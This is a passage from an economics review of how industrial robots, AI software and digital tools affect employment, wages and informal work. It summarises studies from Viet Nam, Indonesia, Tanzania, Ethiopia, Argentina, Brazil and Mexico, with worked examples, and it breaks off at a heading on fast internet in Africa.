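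Subsidies may also have made the Chinese results worse, because they can make robots worth buying even when they barely lower costs. Giuntella and colleagues report that Guangdong province promised $150 billion for robots and automation centres. Comparing subsidised and unsubsidised robots in the same industry would test this explanation directly.

### Small firms near automated factories

Robot users in Viet Nam are mostly foreign-owned firms and exporters, and Arias and colleagues describe large exporters as the typical adopters in many other countries. The Indonesian plant data exclude firms with fewer than 20 workers. None of the four studies shows whether a ten-person workshop that buys a robot then hires more workers, but they suggest how such a workshop might fare near a factory that has bought several robots.

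A small firm might become a supplier. In Indonesia, plants exposed to robots bought more from domestic firms and spent more on services, and plants that supplied automating industries seem to have hired. But those suppliers had at least 20 workers, and a smaller workshop may struggle to deliver thousands of identical parts on time. In Viet Nam, imports rose at least as fast as exports, so much of the new demand for components may have gone to foreign suppliers. Local firms that repair buildings, deliver goods or cook lunches face less foreign competition.

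The workshop might also have to compete with the factory for workers. Formal wages in Viet Nam rose by about 3 to 5 per cent for each extra robot per thousand workers. In the earlier example, where wages make up 60 per cent of the shop's costs, a 5 per cent pay rise adds 3 per cent to the cost of each unit. If the shop raises its prices to match and its price elasticity of demand is 1.5, it sells about 4 per cent less. New residents with factory wages might make up for that by buying more furniture. An unregistered shop would face less pressure to raise pay, since informal wages did not clearly rise.

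If the factory makes the same product, the workshop could also lose customers. Calì and Presidente estimate that ten more robots per thousand workers in an Indonesian industry led to 41 more plants closing each year and only 17 more opening. The result is statistically weak, and some of the plants counted as closed may have shrunk below 20 workers and dropped out of the data. Still, it suggests that a district's total employment can grow while smaller firms in an automating industry close.

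Finally, small and informal businesses may take in people who have lost factory jobs. In Viet Nam, informal work became more common among low-skilled workers in exposed districts, and self-employment rose nearby. Some of the newly self-employed may have been displaced machine operators with no better choice, while others may have opened food stalls because factory workers had more money to spend. Informal wages did not fall, which suggests that demand grew along with the number of people looking for informal work. But the Vietnamese survey did not record what self-employed people earned, so it is impossible to tell whether the typical stallholder was busier or shared the same customers with more competitors.

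## African manufacturing and the split between productivity and jobs

In Tanzania, large factories have become much more productive without hiring many more people, while small manufacturers have hired quickly without becoming more productive. Ethiopia has a milder version of the same split. In *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle*, Diao, Ellis and colleagues (2024) attribute the split to modern production methods that suit rich countries, where labour is expensive. Other researchers have visited African factories that automated and found that most kept their workers or hired more. Both findings can be true, because a factory can keep its workers and still add very few.

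### Who became more productive and who hired

Diao and colleagues used government surveys of manufacturers with at least ten workers. The surveys covered about 3,500 firms in Tanzania between 2008 and 2016 and more than 9,000 in Ethiopia between 1996 and 2017. For Ethiopia, they added five surveys, from 2002 to 2014, of workshops with powered machinery and fewer than ten workers (three on average). Productivity here means value added (sales minus the cost of materials) per worker. The table shows yearly growth in the average industry, including the effect of firms opening and closing.

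| Firms | Value added per worker | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, 10–49 workers | No clear growth | +8.6% |
| Tanzania, 50 or more | +7% | Little growth |
| Ethiopia, under 10 | No clear growth | +17% |
| Ethiopia, 10–49 | About +6% | +6.3% |
| Ethiopia, 50 or more | About +6% | +3.5% |

The split between productivity and jobs is clear in Tanzania, but Ethiopian firms with 10 to 49 workers gained both. Large Ethiopian firms also added jobs, at 3.5 per cent a year, a rate that would double their workforce in about 20 years. The estimates for the smallest Ethiopian workshops are imprecise. Diao, Ellis and colleagues (2021) wrote in a working paper that small firms had no productivity growth at all, but softened the claim before publication.

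Much of the hiring came from new firms. In Tanzania, the average existing firm barely changed its workforce, whatever its size. Employment in existing Ethiopian firms with 10 to 49 workers grew by about 2 per cent a year, far less than the 6.3 per cent for their industries. Many of the new jobs may not have lasted, since 29 per cent of Tanzania's small firms disappeared from the survey each year, though some of those had probably just shrunk below ten workers.

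As the economies of Taiwan and Viet Nam took off, firms with ten or more workers provided a growing share of manufacturing jobs, while in Tanzania and Ethiopia that share fell. In *Labor Productivity Growth and Industrialization in Africa*, McMillan and Zeufack (2021) found a similar pattern more widely in Africa. Many new small manufacturers opened, while large ones had strong productivity growth but added few jobs. McMillan also co-wrote the Tanzania and Ethiopia study, so the two findings are not fully independent. ECDPM's *Towards a continental industrial policy* cites other research suggesting that Africa's long industrial decline has slowly reversed, mainly through informal firms.

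### A machine that only keeps the factory open

Diao and colleagues explain the split with a model in which a factory has to automate because its foreign competitors did. Suppose a Tanzanian shoe factory has 100 workers, makes 1,000 pairs a day at a cost of $9 each, and exports them at the world price of $10. A new machine cuts costs in rich countries, and competition lowers the world price to $8. With its old methods, the Tanzanian factory would now lose $1 on every pair.

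If the factory buys the machine, a pair costs $7.50, because credit is expensive and technicians are scarce. Those shortages get worse as the factory expands, so it makes only 800 pairs a day. The machine halves the labour needed for each pair, so the factory employs 40 workers at that output.

The furniture workshop in the earlier examples won customers by automating and lowering its price. The shoe factory wins none, because its competitors lowered their prices first. The machine's invention eliminated 60 of the factory's 100 jobs, but adopting it saved the other 40, because the factory would have closed if only its competitors had the machine. Small firms, such as a cobbler selling in a village market, face less pressure from world prices and can keep using the old methods, so they go on absorbing workers.

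Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist and one of the study's authors, has made a broader version of this argument. As Fox and Signé summarise it, factories everywhere have come to use more capital per worker, partly to make quality more consistent, and poor countries have to import expensive machines to compete. This makes low wages less of an advantage, and Diao and colleagues conclude that manufacturing can provide fewer jobs in Africa than it once did elsewhere. They see signs of this even in clothing, one of the most labour-intensive industries. Large foreign garment firms that entered Viet Nam after 2014 had four to five times as much capital per worker as those that entered earlier.

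### How much capital African factories use

To test the explanation, Diao and colleagues compared African factories with those in the Czech Republic, a rich country that exports a lot of manufactured goods. The figures are averages from 2010 to 2016 or 2017.

| Capital per worker (Czech manufacturing = 100) | Tanzania | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with 10–49 workers | 31 | 15 |
| All large firms | 45 | 22 |
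| Most capital-intensive tenth of large firms | 242 | 81 |
| Middle 80 per cent of large firms | 32 | 15 |
| Large firms that entered before 2010 | 33 | 18 |
| Large firms that entered from 2010 | 59 | 24 |
| Exporters | 44 | 21 |

These figures are high for countries where economy-wide capital per worker is only about 4 to 11 per cent of the Czech level. Newer large firms also use more capital than older ones, as the explanation predicts.

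The middle 80 per cent of large firms use almost the same amount of capital per worker as firms with 10 to 49 workers. Heavy investment in machinery therefore does not explain well why most large firms hired more slowly than small ones. It is a much better explanation for the top tenth of large firms, which produce about a quarter of manufacturing value added with less than a tenth of the workforce.

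Exporters also do not fit the explanation. They face the most pressure from world prices, yet they use about as much capital as other manufacturers, and in Ethiopia they added jobs faster than firms that did not export. The two countries' high capital use also partly reflects what they make. Most of their textile and clothing workers make textiles, which requires a lot of machinery, while Viet Nam has moved far more of its workers into sewing clothes.

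Diao and colleagues also estimated that when capital per worker in an industry doubled, large firms employed about 5 per cent fewer people in Ethiopia and 4 per cent fewer in Tanzania. (The article's text gives effects about a hundred times larger than its results table implies.) In Viet Nam, the fall was about 19 per cent. These estimates hold the industry's sales constant, so they leave out most of the effect of gaining or losing customers. Viet Nam had the largest fall even though its factory jobs grew most. Its manufacturers evidently sold enough extra goods to hire anyway, and the more important question may be why large African firms did not.

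### Other explanations for slow hiring

Expensive electricity is one possible explanation for the split. According to AmCham South Africa's *Manufacturing success*, industrial users pay 18 to 23 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Kenya and 12 to 15 in Tanzania, but only 1 or 2 in Ethiopia. Ethiopia's large firms hired faster than Tanzania's, which fits this explanation, but more slowly than Ethiopia's smaller firms. If power was that cheap in Ethiopia during the study, its price cannot explain the whole split. Power cuts may matter more than price, and they can happen even where electricity is cheap.

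Slow transport could keep factories from exporting. Fox and Signé report that border delays in African countries other than South Africa are much longer than in other developing regions. Only about 10 per cent of the Tanzanian survey records and 5 per cent of the Ethiopian ones come from exporters. A factory that can sell only in a small home market has less reason to hire. Yet large Tanzanian firms raised value added per worker by about 8 per cent a year with a steady workforce. Their total value added therefore grew at about the same rate, which means they were selling more or earning more on each sale.

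The firms may have been earning more on each sale. Wages make up only 11 to 13 per cent of manufacturers' value added in Tanzania and Ethiopia, compared with almost 40 per cent in Czech manufacturing. Diao and colleagues see this as evidence that high wages are not holding back hiring. The low wage share would also fit a market where a few large firms face little competition, keep their cost savings as profit and have no need to expand. The researchers had no price data, so they could not test this explanation.

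Diao and colleagues doubt that a lack of credit is the cause. If it were keeping good firms small, small firms should be unusually productive and medium-sized ones unusually rare, but they found neither. They also argue that business conditions cannot be very bad, since new firms open at least as often as in Viet Nam. The rate of new openings is weak evidence, because firms also disappear from the data much faster. In Tanzania, 23 per cent of large firms disappeared each year, compared with 7 per cent in Viet Nam.

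A shortage of managers is harder to rule out. An able manager might make one factory more productive every year but have nobody to run a second. Fewer than one in ten firms in either country belongs to a larger group, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. ODI Global's *Making the case for African manufacturing* (2026) concludes that capital is available but firms are not well enough prepared for investment. That evidence comes from a programme to attract foreign investors, so it has little bearing on small workshops.

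Survey errors could exaggerate the split. The main Ethiopian estimates count only permanent staff, so a factory that grew by hiring seasonal workers would seem not to have grown. Adding seasonal workers does not change the results, although the records of them are unreliable. The survey also missed many factories in Ethiopia's new industrial parks. Including them made little difference, but two of the three parks opened in 2016 and 2017, just as the data end. The study therefore does not measure how many jobs the parks later created.

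### Factories that automated without cutting jobs

At the A to Z garment factory in Tanzania, automated laser cutters took over work from the people who cut the cloth. Better cutting brought in more orders, and the factory ended up with about 5 per cent more jobs, according to research that Fox and Signé cite.

In *Navigating the Automation Era*, Walter, Triki and colleagues (2024) found similar results at other factories. Working for two policy institutes, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change and ODI, they carried out 33 interviews and factory visits in Kenya, Ghana and South Africa. They chose car making, food and drink, and textiles and clothing because these industries differ in how much technology they use. Walter and Anzolin date the research to 2022 in *Navigating the Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR)*.

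In the most advanced plants, new digital production technologies had mostly not caused net job losses, and the firms were growing and hiring. One reason is that machines already did most of the routine work, so there were few workers left to replace. The new sensors and software mainly made those machines more precise and less wasteful. Automation could displace much more labour in a workshop where people still do the sawing by hand. The advanced plants also needed fewer manual workers and more engineers and IT graduates. The summary of the full report, ODI's *Economic transformation in the fourth industrial revolution* (2024), warns that these technologies threaten low-skilled manufacturing jobs.

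Christian Parschau and Jostein Hauge studied South African clothing factories through 26 interviews, mainly with company representatives and consultants, but also with government and union officials, who had less reason to defend the companies. In their summary, Hauge and Parschau (2020) report that automation had not reduced employment and had sometimes increased it, because higher productivity led to lower prices and more orders from retailers. Thin profit margins, a shortage of technicians and the difficulty of handling soft fabric had kept many tasks manual, especially sewing.

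It is unclear where the retailers' extra orders came from. Whitfield and Mkhabela (2023) describe a South African textile and clothing industry that was stagnating even before the country opened to imports in the mid-1990s. In such an industry, the extra orders may have been taken from other local factories, though some may have replaced imports.

Evidence from South African car plants is also mixed. Macpherson and Werner (2025), in *Continuum of job loss and job creation*, surveyed and interviewed managers and employees about robots that work alongside people. Respondents reported both job losses and job gains, but gains more often. The sample was not random, and the study relies on perceptions rather than company records. In The Knowledge Warehouse's *South Africa’s auto industry highlights the social and employment cost of innovation*, a car worker describes five robots that cut a press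 line from 20 operators to four. The company moved the other 16 to different departments "for now". A headcount taken that week would show no job losses, but the 16 may lose their jobs the next time orders fall.

Like the firm surveys, interviews at working factories miss the jobs lost at factories that have closed. Some of those factories may have closed because of imports, some because automated rivals took their customers, and some because they borrowed to automate and failed to repay the loan. Union officials may know about these closures, but they can rarely say which cause mattered most.

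Even without this bias, the case studies would not contradict the Tanzanian data, in which large firms also kept their workforces steady. Value added per worker that grows 8 per cent a year rises by about 85 per cent in eight years. A factory that achieves this with the same 100 people has cut no jobs, but at its old productivity it would have needed about 85 more people to produce the same output. Those 85 jobs cannot simply be counted as lost, because the factory might never have won the extra sales without becoming more productive.

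### Will automation matter much for African jobs?

Fox and Signé expect Industry 4.0 to have only a small effect on the overall mix of African jobs in the next decade or so. Their best evidence is that about 89 per cent of African workers are in informal work, 64 per cent are self-employed or work for their families, and manufacturing accounts for only 5 per cent of employment in the region's low-income countries. If manufacturing there lost or gained a tenth of its jobs, total employment would change by only half a per cent.

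However, another 25 per cent of African workers are informal employees, including casual farm workers. Fox and Signé expect tractors to replace some seasonal farm work and report that drones can spray crops about 40 times faster than people. Losing this work would hardly affect the number of formal jobs, but it could cost poor households many days of pay.

The workforce is also growing too fast for formal employers to absorb. About 11 of every 100 African workers have formal jobs. If the workforce grew by 3 per cent a year, formal jobs would have to grow by about 27 per cent a year to employ all the newcomers, far more than any plausible gain from technology could provide.

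Fox and Signé's argument that capital costs too much for firms to replace many workers is less secure. Research they cite from 2018 estimated that robots would cost more than Kenyan furniture workers for at least a decade. But the most capital-intensive large firms in Tanzania have more than twice as much capital per worker as Czech manufacturers, even though Tanzanian wages are low. A firm may buy machines because customers demand consistent quality, even when workers would cost less.

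They also point out that most African countries cannot lose factory jobs on the scale of the United States, because they never had that many. This is true of existing jobs, but if cheap labour no longer attracts manufacturers, these countries could miss out on new factories, and surveys cannot count the jobs those factories would have created.

Poor infrastructure should slow adoption as well. When Fox and Signé wrote, only 27 per cent of rural African adults had ever used the internet, and 20 per cent of rural people in the region's low-income countries had electricity. These barriers matter more for factory machines than for phones, and mobile money spread quickly despite them.

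Their hopes for services have held up less well. They expected new formal jobs in online retail, logistics and outsourced office work, where they thought technology would mostly help workers rather than replace them. They published in March 2022, before ChatGPT, and Garg and colleagues have since found that routine clerical work makes up much of what machines could feasibly take over in low-income economies.

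### Becoming more productive while still hiring

Ethiopia's smaller manufacturers suggest that a firm can become more productive and still hire. At existing firms' average growth rates, one with 12 workers would have about 13 after five years, and each worker would produce over a fifth more. These firms had only 15 per cent as much capital per worker as Czech manufacturers, so they did not need the most advanced machinery. Diao and colleagues do not show which technologies the firms bought, or why similar firms in Tanzania made no such progress.

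Growing into a large firm would not be bad for jobs either. A workshop that expands from ten workers to 60 and then stops hiring has still created 50 jobs. Diao and colleagues grouped firms by their average size and did not study how often small ones become large, so their figures are not evidence that technology makes small firms grow large and then stop hiring.

Some small firms may grow because large ones automate. In Kenya, Walter and colleagues found small teams of engineers and data specialists who install new equipment in factories and help manufacturers use it. These jobs are few so far and require scarce skills.

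For most small manufacturers, the greater risk is probably competition from an automated factory. Small and large firms in Tanzania and Ethiopia often work in the same industries, particularly food, but they do not always serve the same customers. A village miller may grind a farmer's own grain for a fee, while a large mill sells bags of flour to supermarkets. Better roads would help the miller get spare parts and the large mill get its flour to port, but they would also bring cheap flour to the village.

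## Robots, software and informal work in Latin America

In Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, areas more exposed to robots between 2004 and 2016 ended up with fewer formal jobs than other areas, but the share of people in work did not clearly differ. Many people who missed out on formal jobs seem to have taken informal work instead. Two more encouraging studies of Brazil's formal workforce found that cheaper tools and factory software created jobs for people with little schooling, but their records leave out informal workers.

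### What happens after a layoff

Suppose a Brazilian car-parts factory installs welding robots and dismisses a welder. As a formal worker, the welder can claim unemployment benefit for a few months. If no other factory is hiring when the benefit ends, the welder might sell food on the street, repair gates for neighbours or join an unregistered workshop. Total employment then recovers, but the welder no longer builds up a pension and can't claim unemployment benefit if the new work ends, because the insurance covers only formal workers.

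The new work will probably also pay less. The table shows average monthly pay in the household surveys used in *The impact of Robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023), in 2011 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Type of work | Argentina, 2016 | Brazil, 2015 | Mexico, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal employees | $1,181 | $840 | $969 |
| Informal employees | $613 | $478 | $535 |
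| Self-employed | $760 | $771 | $440 |

Informal employees earned 43 to 48 per cent less than formal ones. The welder might not lose that much, since formal workers tend to have more schooling and would probably earn more in any job. Self-employment paid almost as well as formal work in Brazil but less than half as much in Mexico. The self-employment averages include lawyers and dentists, so they are a poor guide to what a food stall owner earns.

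Robots mainly threaten formal jobs because large firms can best afford robots and hire mostly formal workers. Brambilla and colleagues point out that inspectors are more likely to catch a large firm hiring off the books. A small workshop can more easily employ a welder informally and avoid the taxes. Cheap informal labour also gives the workshop's owner less reason to buy a machine, as in the earlier example of the $6,000 cutter.

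### Robots in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico

Between 2004 and 2016, the number of industrial robots rose from 2,500 to about 20,000 in Mexico, from 200 to more than 10,000 in Brazil, and from almost none to 2,000 in Argentina. Brambilla and colleagues compared 91 areas: 32 Argentine cities and the urban parts of 27 Brazilian and 32 Mexican states. They estimated each area's robot exposure as the district studies of Asia and Turkey did, using robot adoption in Europe as the instrument. Their informality rate is the share of employees without pension contributions, so it excludes the self-employed.

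By 2016, average exposure was still only 0.09 robots per thousand workers in Brazil, 0.17 in Argentina and 0.28 in Mexico. The table therefore shows the estimated effect of an extra 0.1 robots per thousand workers.

| Outcome | Change | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | +0.4 percentage points | Yes |
| Informality rate among employees | +0.9 percentage points | Yes |
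| Formal employee jobs | −2.6% | Yes |
| Informal employee jobs | +1.3% | No |
| Self-employment | +1.9% | No |
| Average formal wage | −1.0% | No |
| Average informal wage | −0.5% | No |

In an area with 500 formal employees, 250 informal employees and 250 self-employed people, these percentages mean that an extra 0.1 robots per thousand workers would lead to about 13 fewer formal jobs, three more informal ones and five more self-employed people. Total employment would fall by only five, or half a per cent, a change too small for the study to distinguish from zero. Counting only total jobs would therefore miss most of the damage. The increases in informal jobs and self-employment are uncertain, but the separate estimates for unemployment and informality imply a similar pattern.

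These are differences between areas, and in most areas the labour market was improving. The informality rate fell from 47 to 33 per cent in Argentina and from 31 to 19 per cent in Brazil, although it rose from 54 to 59 per cent in Mexico. In many exposed areas, formal work probably still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. The typical person affected may therefore be a school-leaver whom the factory never hired, rather than a dismissed welder.

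The results by age fit this interpretation. Unemployment and informality rose most among people aged 18 to 35, and did not clearly change among those over 50. But older workers in informal jobs lost pay, as did formal employees aged 36 to 49.

People with only primary education became more likely to be unemployed, while those who had finished secondary school lost formal jobs and moved into informal ones. Brambilla and colleagues suggest that the least educated had less scope to move into informal work because 48 per cent of employees in that group were already informal, compared with 28 per cent of employees with secondary education. In Viet Nam, by contrast, Arias and colleagues found that low-skilled workers moved from formal jobs into informal work or to other districts.

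The estimates are too large to be the effect of robots alone. In the example, 0.1 robots per thousand workers eliminated 13 formal jobs per thousand, or 130 jobs per robot. Brambilla and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are large, and think their measure may also reflect software, outsourcing and other changes firms made at the same time.

As in Turkey, the car industry is another concern, because it accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation behind the estimates. However, the results change little without the six areas most dependent on car making. Under a stricter calculation that allows for shocks hitting areas with similar industries, the fall in formal jobs is no longer statistically significant, but the rises in unemployment and informality still are. The evidence that robots worsened the mix of jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many formal jobs they eliminated.

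### Machines that replace workers and machines that help them

Industrial robots made up only 3 per cent of Brazil's spending on imported capital goods in 2019. In *Robots, Tools, and Jobs*, de Souza and Li (2023) tried to cover the rest by sorting 535 types of imported machine into "robots", which replace workers, and "tools", which workers operate.

They did this by comparing the official customs description of each type of machine with Wikipedia articles on industrial robots and on power tools, hand tools and cutting tools. A program measured how many words the description shared with each article, then put the machine in the group of the closest one. Words such as "automatic" and "numerical" were associated with robots, and "hand" and "operate" with tools. The furniture workshop's computer-controlled cutter would probably count as a robot, and a bandsaw as a tool.

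This method puts 11 per cent of spending on imported machinery in the robot group and 89 per cent in the tool group. Every machine has to go into one of the two groups, so some of the tools may well replace workers. A bandsaw, for example, needs an operator but cuts far more wood per hour than a person with a handsaw. The main results held when de Souza and Li kept only the clearest cases, and when they had an AI model sort the machines.

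The researchers used a change in import tariffs to separate the effect of machines from that of a boom. In the early 2000s Brazil lowered its tariffs on capital goods from 14 per cent to an average of 8 per cent, under pressure from the other members of Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. The cuts varied by machine, so some industries gained cheaper robots and others cheaper tools. The researchers compared five-year changes in formal employment across 181 industries in 538 local areas between 1997 and 2014. They expected cheaper robots to matter most where work was routine, and cheaper tools where people worked with their hands.

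| Effect of 1% more imports on | Robots | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| All formal jobs | −0.22% | +0.17% |
| Jobs for people who did not finish secondary school | −0.23% | +0.17% |
| Wages of people who did not finish secondary school | −0.05% | +0.04% |
| Jobs operating machines | −0.19% | +0.23% |
| Administrative jobs | −0.13% | +0.11% |
| Management jobs | No clear change | No clear change |

If imports of robots and tools rise by the same percentage, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. But Brazil spends about eight times as much on tools as on robots, so a 1 per cent rise in tool imports costs about eight times as much as a 1 per cent rise in robot imports. These estimates imply that formal employment would fall if firms moved a fixed budget from tools to robots.

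Cheaper robots also led firms to import more tools. De Souza and Li attribute this to the productivity effect: as production grew, firms needed more tools for the work that people still did. When they leave tools out of the calculation, the estimated effect of robots on formal jobs is close to zero. They regard this estimate as biased, and it is biased as a measure of what robots do when nothing else changes. But it is the more useful estimate for a government deciding whether to cut the tariff on robots, because it includes the effect of the tools that firms go on to buy. It also suggests that robots took over some of low-skilled workers' tasks, but that growth in production prevented a net loss of jobs among them.

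The percentages are a poor guide to the effect of a first robot purchase. Many industries in small areas import no robots, and percentage growth from zero is undefined, so the researchers added one dollar to every figure. An industry that went from no robots to $10,000 worth would therefore appear to increase its imports ten-thousandfold. Taken literally, the estimate implies that this industry would lose 87 per cent of its formal jobs.

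De Souza and Li also built a model of the Brazilian economy to estimate national effects, which their comparisons cannot show. In the model, an 80 per cent fall in the price of robots reduces employment by 1.4 per cent, while the same fall in the price of tools barely changes it. Firms produce more in both cases, but only cheaper tools narrow the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

The study is much less informative about informal work, which its employment records leave out. As an indirect check, the researchers looked at fines for hiring workers informally, of which Brazil issued 12 million during the period. Robots and tools had no clear effect on the number of fines. This is weak evidence, because the fines don't apply to street traders who work alone, and inspectors are less likely to visit a small workshop than a large factory.

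The data include small formal firms only as part of the total for their industry and area. The customs records identify the firm that imported a machine, so a workshop that bought an imported drill from a local dealer would not appear as a buyer. If that workshop hired someone to use the drill, the job would still count toward the total.

### AI in the office and the factory

In *AI in the Office and the Factory*, de Souza (2025) found that in Brazil, one standard deviation more exposure to artificial intelligence, a typical difference, reduced employment in administrative occupations by about 5 per cent and raised it in production occupations by about the same amount. Across all occupations, it raised employment by about 2 per cent.

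The study uses software registrations from Brazil's national patent office, where firms have been able to register programs since 1987 to prove that they own them. Firms describe what each program is for and which techniques it uses, and an examiner checks the description. In 2016, 92 per cent of established software developers had registered at least one program. The number of firms owning AI software grew about fivefold between 2013 and 2024. By de Souza's count, 48 per cent of the AI software was for clerical work and 44 per cent for production, mostly for scheduling work and inspecting products.

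De Souza then used a program to compare descriptions of AI software with the detailed task lists that Brazil's labour ministry publishes for 2,641 occupations. An occupation got a high exposure score if the wording of the two was similar. Software that finds faults in metal parts, for example, would raise a factory inspector's score. The score shows that the software and the inspector deal with the same task, but not whether the software replaces the inspector. To find that out, de Souza looked at how employment in exposed occupations changed between 2003 and 2024.

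De Souza used changes in the cost of writing AI programs to avoid mistaking a boom for an effect of AI. When American programmers post more answers and guides for a programming language, Brazilian developers can write AI software in that language at lower cost. Occupations whose software relies on the language then become more exposed to AI, for reasons unrelated to hiring in Brazil. Guides in Russian and Japanese did not predict AI development in Brazil, which fits this explanation because few Brazilian developers can read them.

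One program in the registry, iMachine, uses sensors to predict when factory equipment will fail and advises its operators. This reduces downtime, which makes it worth employing more operators. According to the Chicago Fed, where de Souza works, iMachine has also taken over performance analysis, maintenance planning and stock control from office staff.

De Souza finds this pattern more generally. AI replaced workers who collected and processed information, such as data-entry clerks, and helped those who use information to make decisions, such as machine operators. In production, the gains went mainly to young, inexperienced and less educated workers, because the software supplied some of the knowledge that a job used to require. In offices, young people doing data processing lost the most. Employment of managers and highly skilled professionals hardly changed.

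A simple model in the paper shows how cheaper AI can have opposite effects. Leaving out a term that all occupations in the same broad group share, the change in an occupation's employment is roughly:

employment change = η / (η + ψ) × (ψ − σ) × AI exposure

Here ψ measures how much demand for a task rises when the task becomes cheaper, σ how easily AI replaces people in it, and η how readily people move into the occupation when pay rises. Suppose ψ and η are both 2 and exposure is 10 per cent. Employment then falls by 5 per cent in an office where AI easily replaces people (σ = 3) and rises by 5 per cent in a factory where σ is 1. Demand responds equally in both, but the response outweighs displacement only in the factory.

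AI raised wages by 0.8 per cent for workers with similar characteristics. Average pay can understate this gain because AI also brought less experienced workers, who earn less, into the exposed occupations. The ratio of high to low pay within an occupation fell by about 2 per cent.

De Souza concludes that AI increased total employment in Brazil, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the contrast between offices and factories. As in the comparisons of districts, people may simply have moved from less exposed occupations to more exposed ones. Some of the new factory workers may also have come from informal work. They would have gained a pension and probably better pay, but the number of people working would not have changed.

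The results also depend on how AI is measured. When de Souza replaced the registry scores with standard measures of which occupations are exposed to AI, the estimated effects on employment became mostly negative. Those measures give office jobs high scores and factory jobs low ones, so they capture the losses better than the gains. The registry has the opposite weakness. It contains only software developed in Brazil, so it would leave out a foreign chatbot that an office worker uses to write letters.

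Small firms may have shared in these changes, since specialist developers write 81 per cent of Brazil's software and license it to many clients. A factory with 15 workers does not need its own programmers to use this software. But the study measures employment by occupation across the whole formal economy, so it cannot show whether small factories hired more operators or lost them to larger ones.

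### A simulation of cheaper AI

None of these studies measures how AI affects informal work. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) explored the question in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* by simulating an economy in which half of all work is informal. Their results follow from assumptions about how firms and households behave and are not observations of any real country.

The formal sector in the model uses machinery, workers and imported AI to make goods that it can sell abroad. The informal sector uses only labour and sells only at home. With the values that the researchers chose, production works like this:

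formal output = productivity × machinery^0.4 × bundle^0.6

bundle = [0.1 × AI^ρ + 0.9 × formal labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

informal output = productivity × informal labour^0.65

With an exponent of 0.65, doubling the number of informal workers raises their total output by only 57 per cent, as when more food stalls open on the same street. The most important number is σ, which again measures how easily AI replaces workers. If AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about σ per cent more AI for each formal worker.

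Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulated a 1 per cent fall in the world price of AI that gradually wears off. In one case AI mostly replaces formal workers (σ = 1.5), and in the other it mostly makes them more useful (σ = 0.8). The table shows the total changes over five years, in thousandths of the model's units.

| Simulated outcome | AI replaces workers | AI helps workers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
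| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

The changes are tiny, partly because the price cut is small and AI has a weight of only a tenth in the bundle, so only their direction matters much. When AI replaces workers, formal employment falls slightly and informal employment rises. When AI helps workers, both rise. Montes-Rojas and colleagues describe this second case as AI expanding the formal sector, but informal employment grows more, because better-off households buy more from informal businesses. Since the two sectors start out the same size, the informal share of work rises in both cases.

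In the simulation, formal jobs fall only when σ is above about 1.35, rather than above 1 as a simpler calculation would predict, because cheaper AI also leads formal firms to invest in machinery and produce more, which creates work for people. The threshold rises to about 1.88 if households readily switch from informal goods to cheaper formal ones. If households tend to buy the two together, formal jobs can fall at lower values of σ, because informal businesses need more workers and formal firms have to pay more to keep theirs.

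Nobody has directly estimated σ for AI in Latin America, so we cannot tell from the model which case is more realistic. The model also uses a single σ for the whole formal sector, but De Souza's results suggest that σ is higher in offices than in factories. If so, formal clerks could lose work while formal machine operators gain it.

The rise in wages also depends on the assumption that people move freely between formal and informal work, nobody is unemployed, and both kinds of work pay the same. In the model, a welder who loses a factory job can start selling food the same day for the same wage. But in the surveys from Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, informal employees earned little more than half as much as formal ones. The model therefore leaves out the pay cut that makes displacement costly, so its wage gains don't show that displaced workers would be better off.

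Some of the supporting evidence is also weak. Montes-Rojas and colleagues compare the simulated rise in informal employment with a range they base on de Souza's study, which has no data on informal workers. Their breakdown of household welfare shows a loss from informal work when AI helps formal workers, even though informal employment and wages both rise in that simulation.

Finally, informal businesses in the model never use AI, but a real street trader with a phone can use a chatbot or accept digital payments. Montes-Rojas and colleagues consider payments separately, as a change that makes informal businesses more productive. Informal work then grows because it has become more attractive, not because people have lost better jobs. Formal firms have to raise wages to keep their staff, and formal employment falls slightly.

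## How internet access, digital payments and AI advice affect hiring

Messaging and payment apps displace almost no work, so if they bring in customers, businesses should need more workers. A well-known study of Africa found that employment rose where fast internet arrived, but a later re-analysis disputes this. Trials with individual businesses show that extra sales don't necessarily create jobs. One AI programme nearly doubled start-ups' revenue without raising their demand for workers, while grants of about $50,000 led Nigerian entrepreneurs to hire.

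### From a new customer to a new worker

A digital tool creates a job in the business that adopts it only if it brings in customers, credit or useful information. The resulting extra sales must earn more than the tool costs and be more than the current staff can handle. The owner must also be able to afford another worker and be willing to trust one.

Suppose a food stall sells $1,000 of meals a month and keeps 30 cents of each dollar after paying for ingredients. Half its customers start using a payment app that charges 1 per cent. If the app attracts enough new customers to raise sales by 5 per cent, the owner earns another $15 and pays about $5 in fees. If regular customers only switch from cash to the app, the owner pays the $5 without earning any more. The number of shops using an app is therefore a poor guide to how much the app has increased their sales.

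A payment app may also help indirectly. A lender might accept its records as proof of steady sales, and the owner could spend the loan on stock. Customers' money goes straight to the owner's account, so the owner can leave an assistant in charge with less fear of theft.

Online selling saves somewhat more labour than a payment app, because customers who browse photographs take up less of a shop assistant's time. But somebody has to pack and deliver their orders. If a courier company delivers them, some of the new work will be outside the shop.

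Even a large rise in orders may not lead to a hire. In the earlier example of a messaging app, 15 per cent more orders raised employment in a ten-person workshop to 11.5, but only because everyone there was already busy. With a 40-hour week, those orders require 60 more hours of work. If each of the ten workers has five idle hours, they can cover 50 of those hours, leaving ten. A carpenter working alone would need only six more hours for the same rise, and could work them on Saturday.

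The extra orders also have to cover a wage. Suppose a tailor makes $2 on each $5 shirt after paying for cloth and thread. An assistant at 50 cents an hour costs $80 a month, so to break even the tailor needs to sell 40 more shirts a month than one person can sew. An app that brings in 20 more orders a month would make the tailor busier and better off, but would not pay for an assistant.

### Fast internet in Africa

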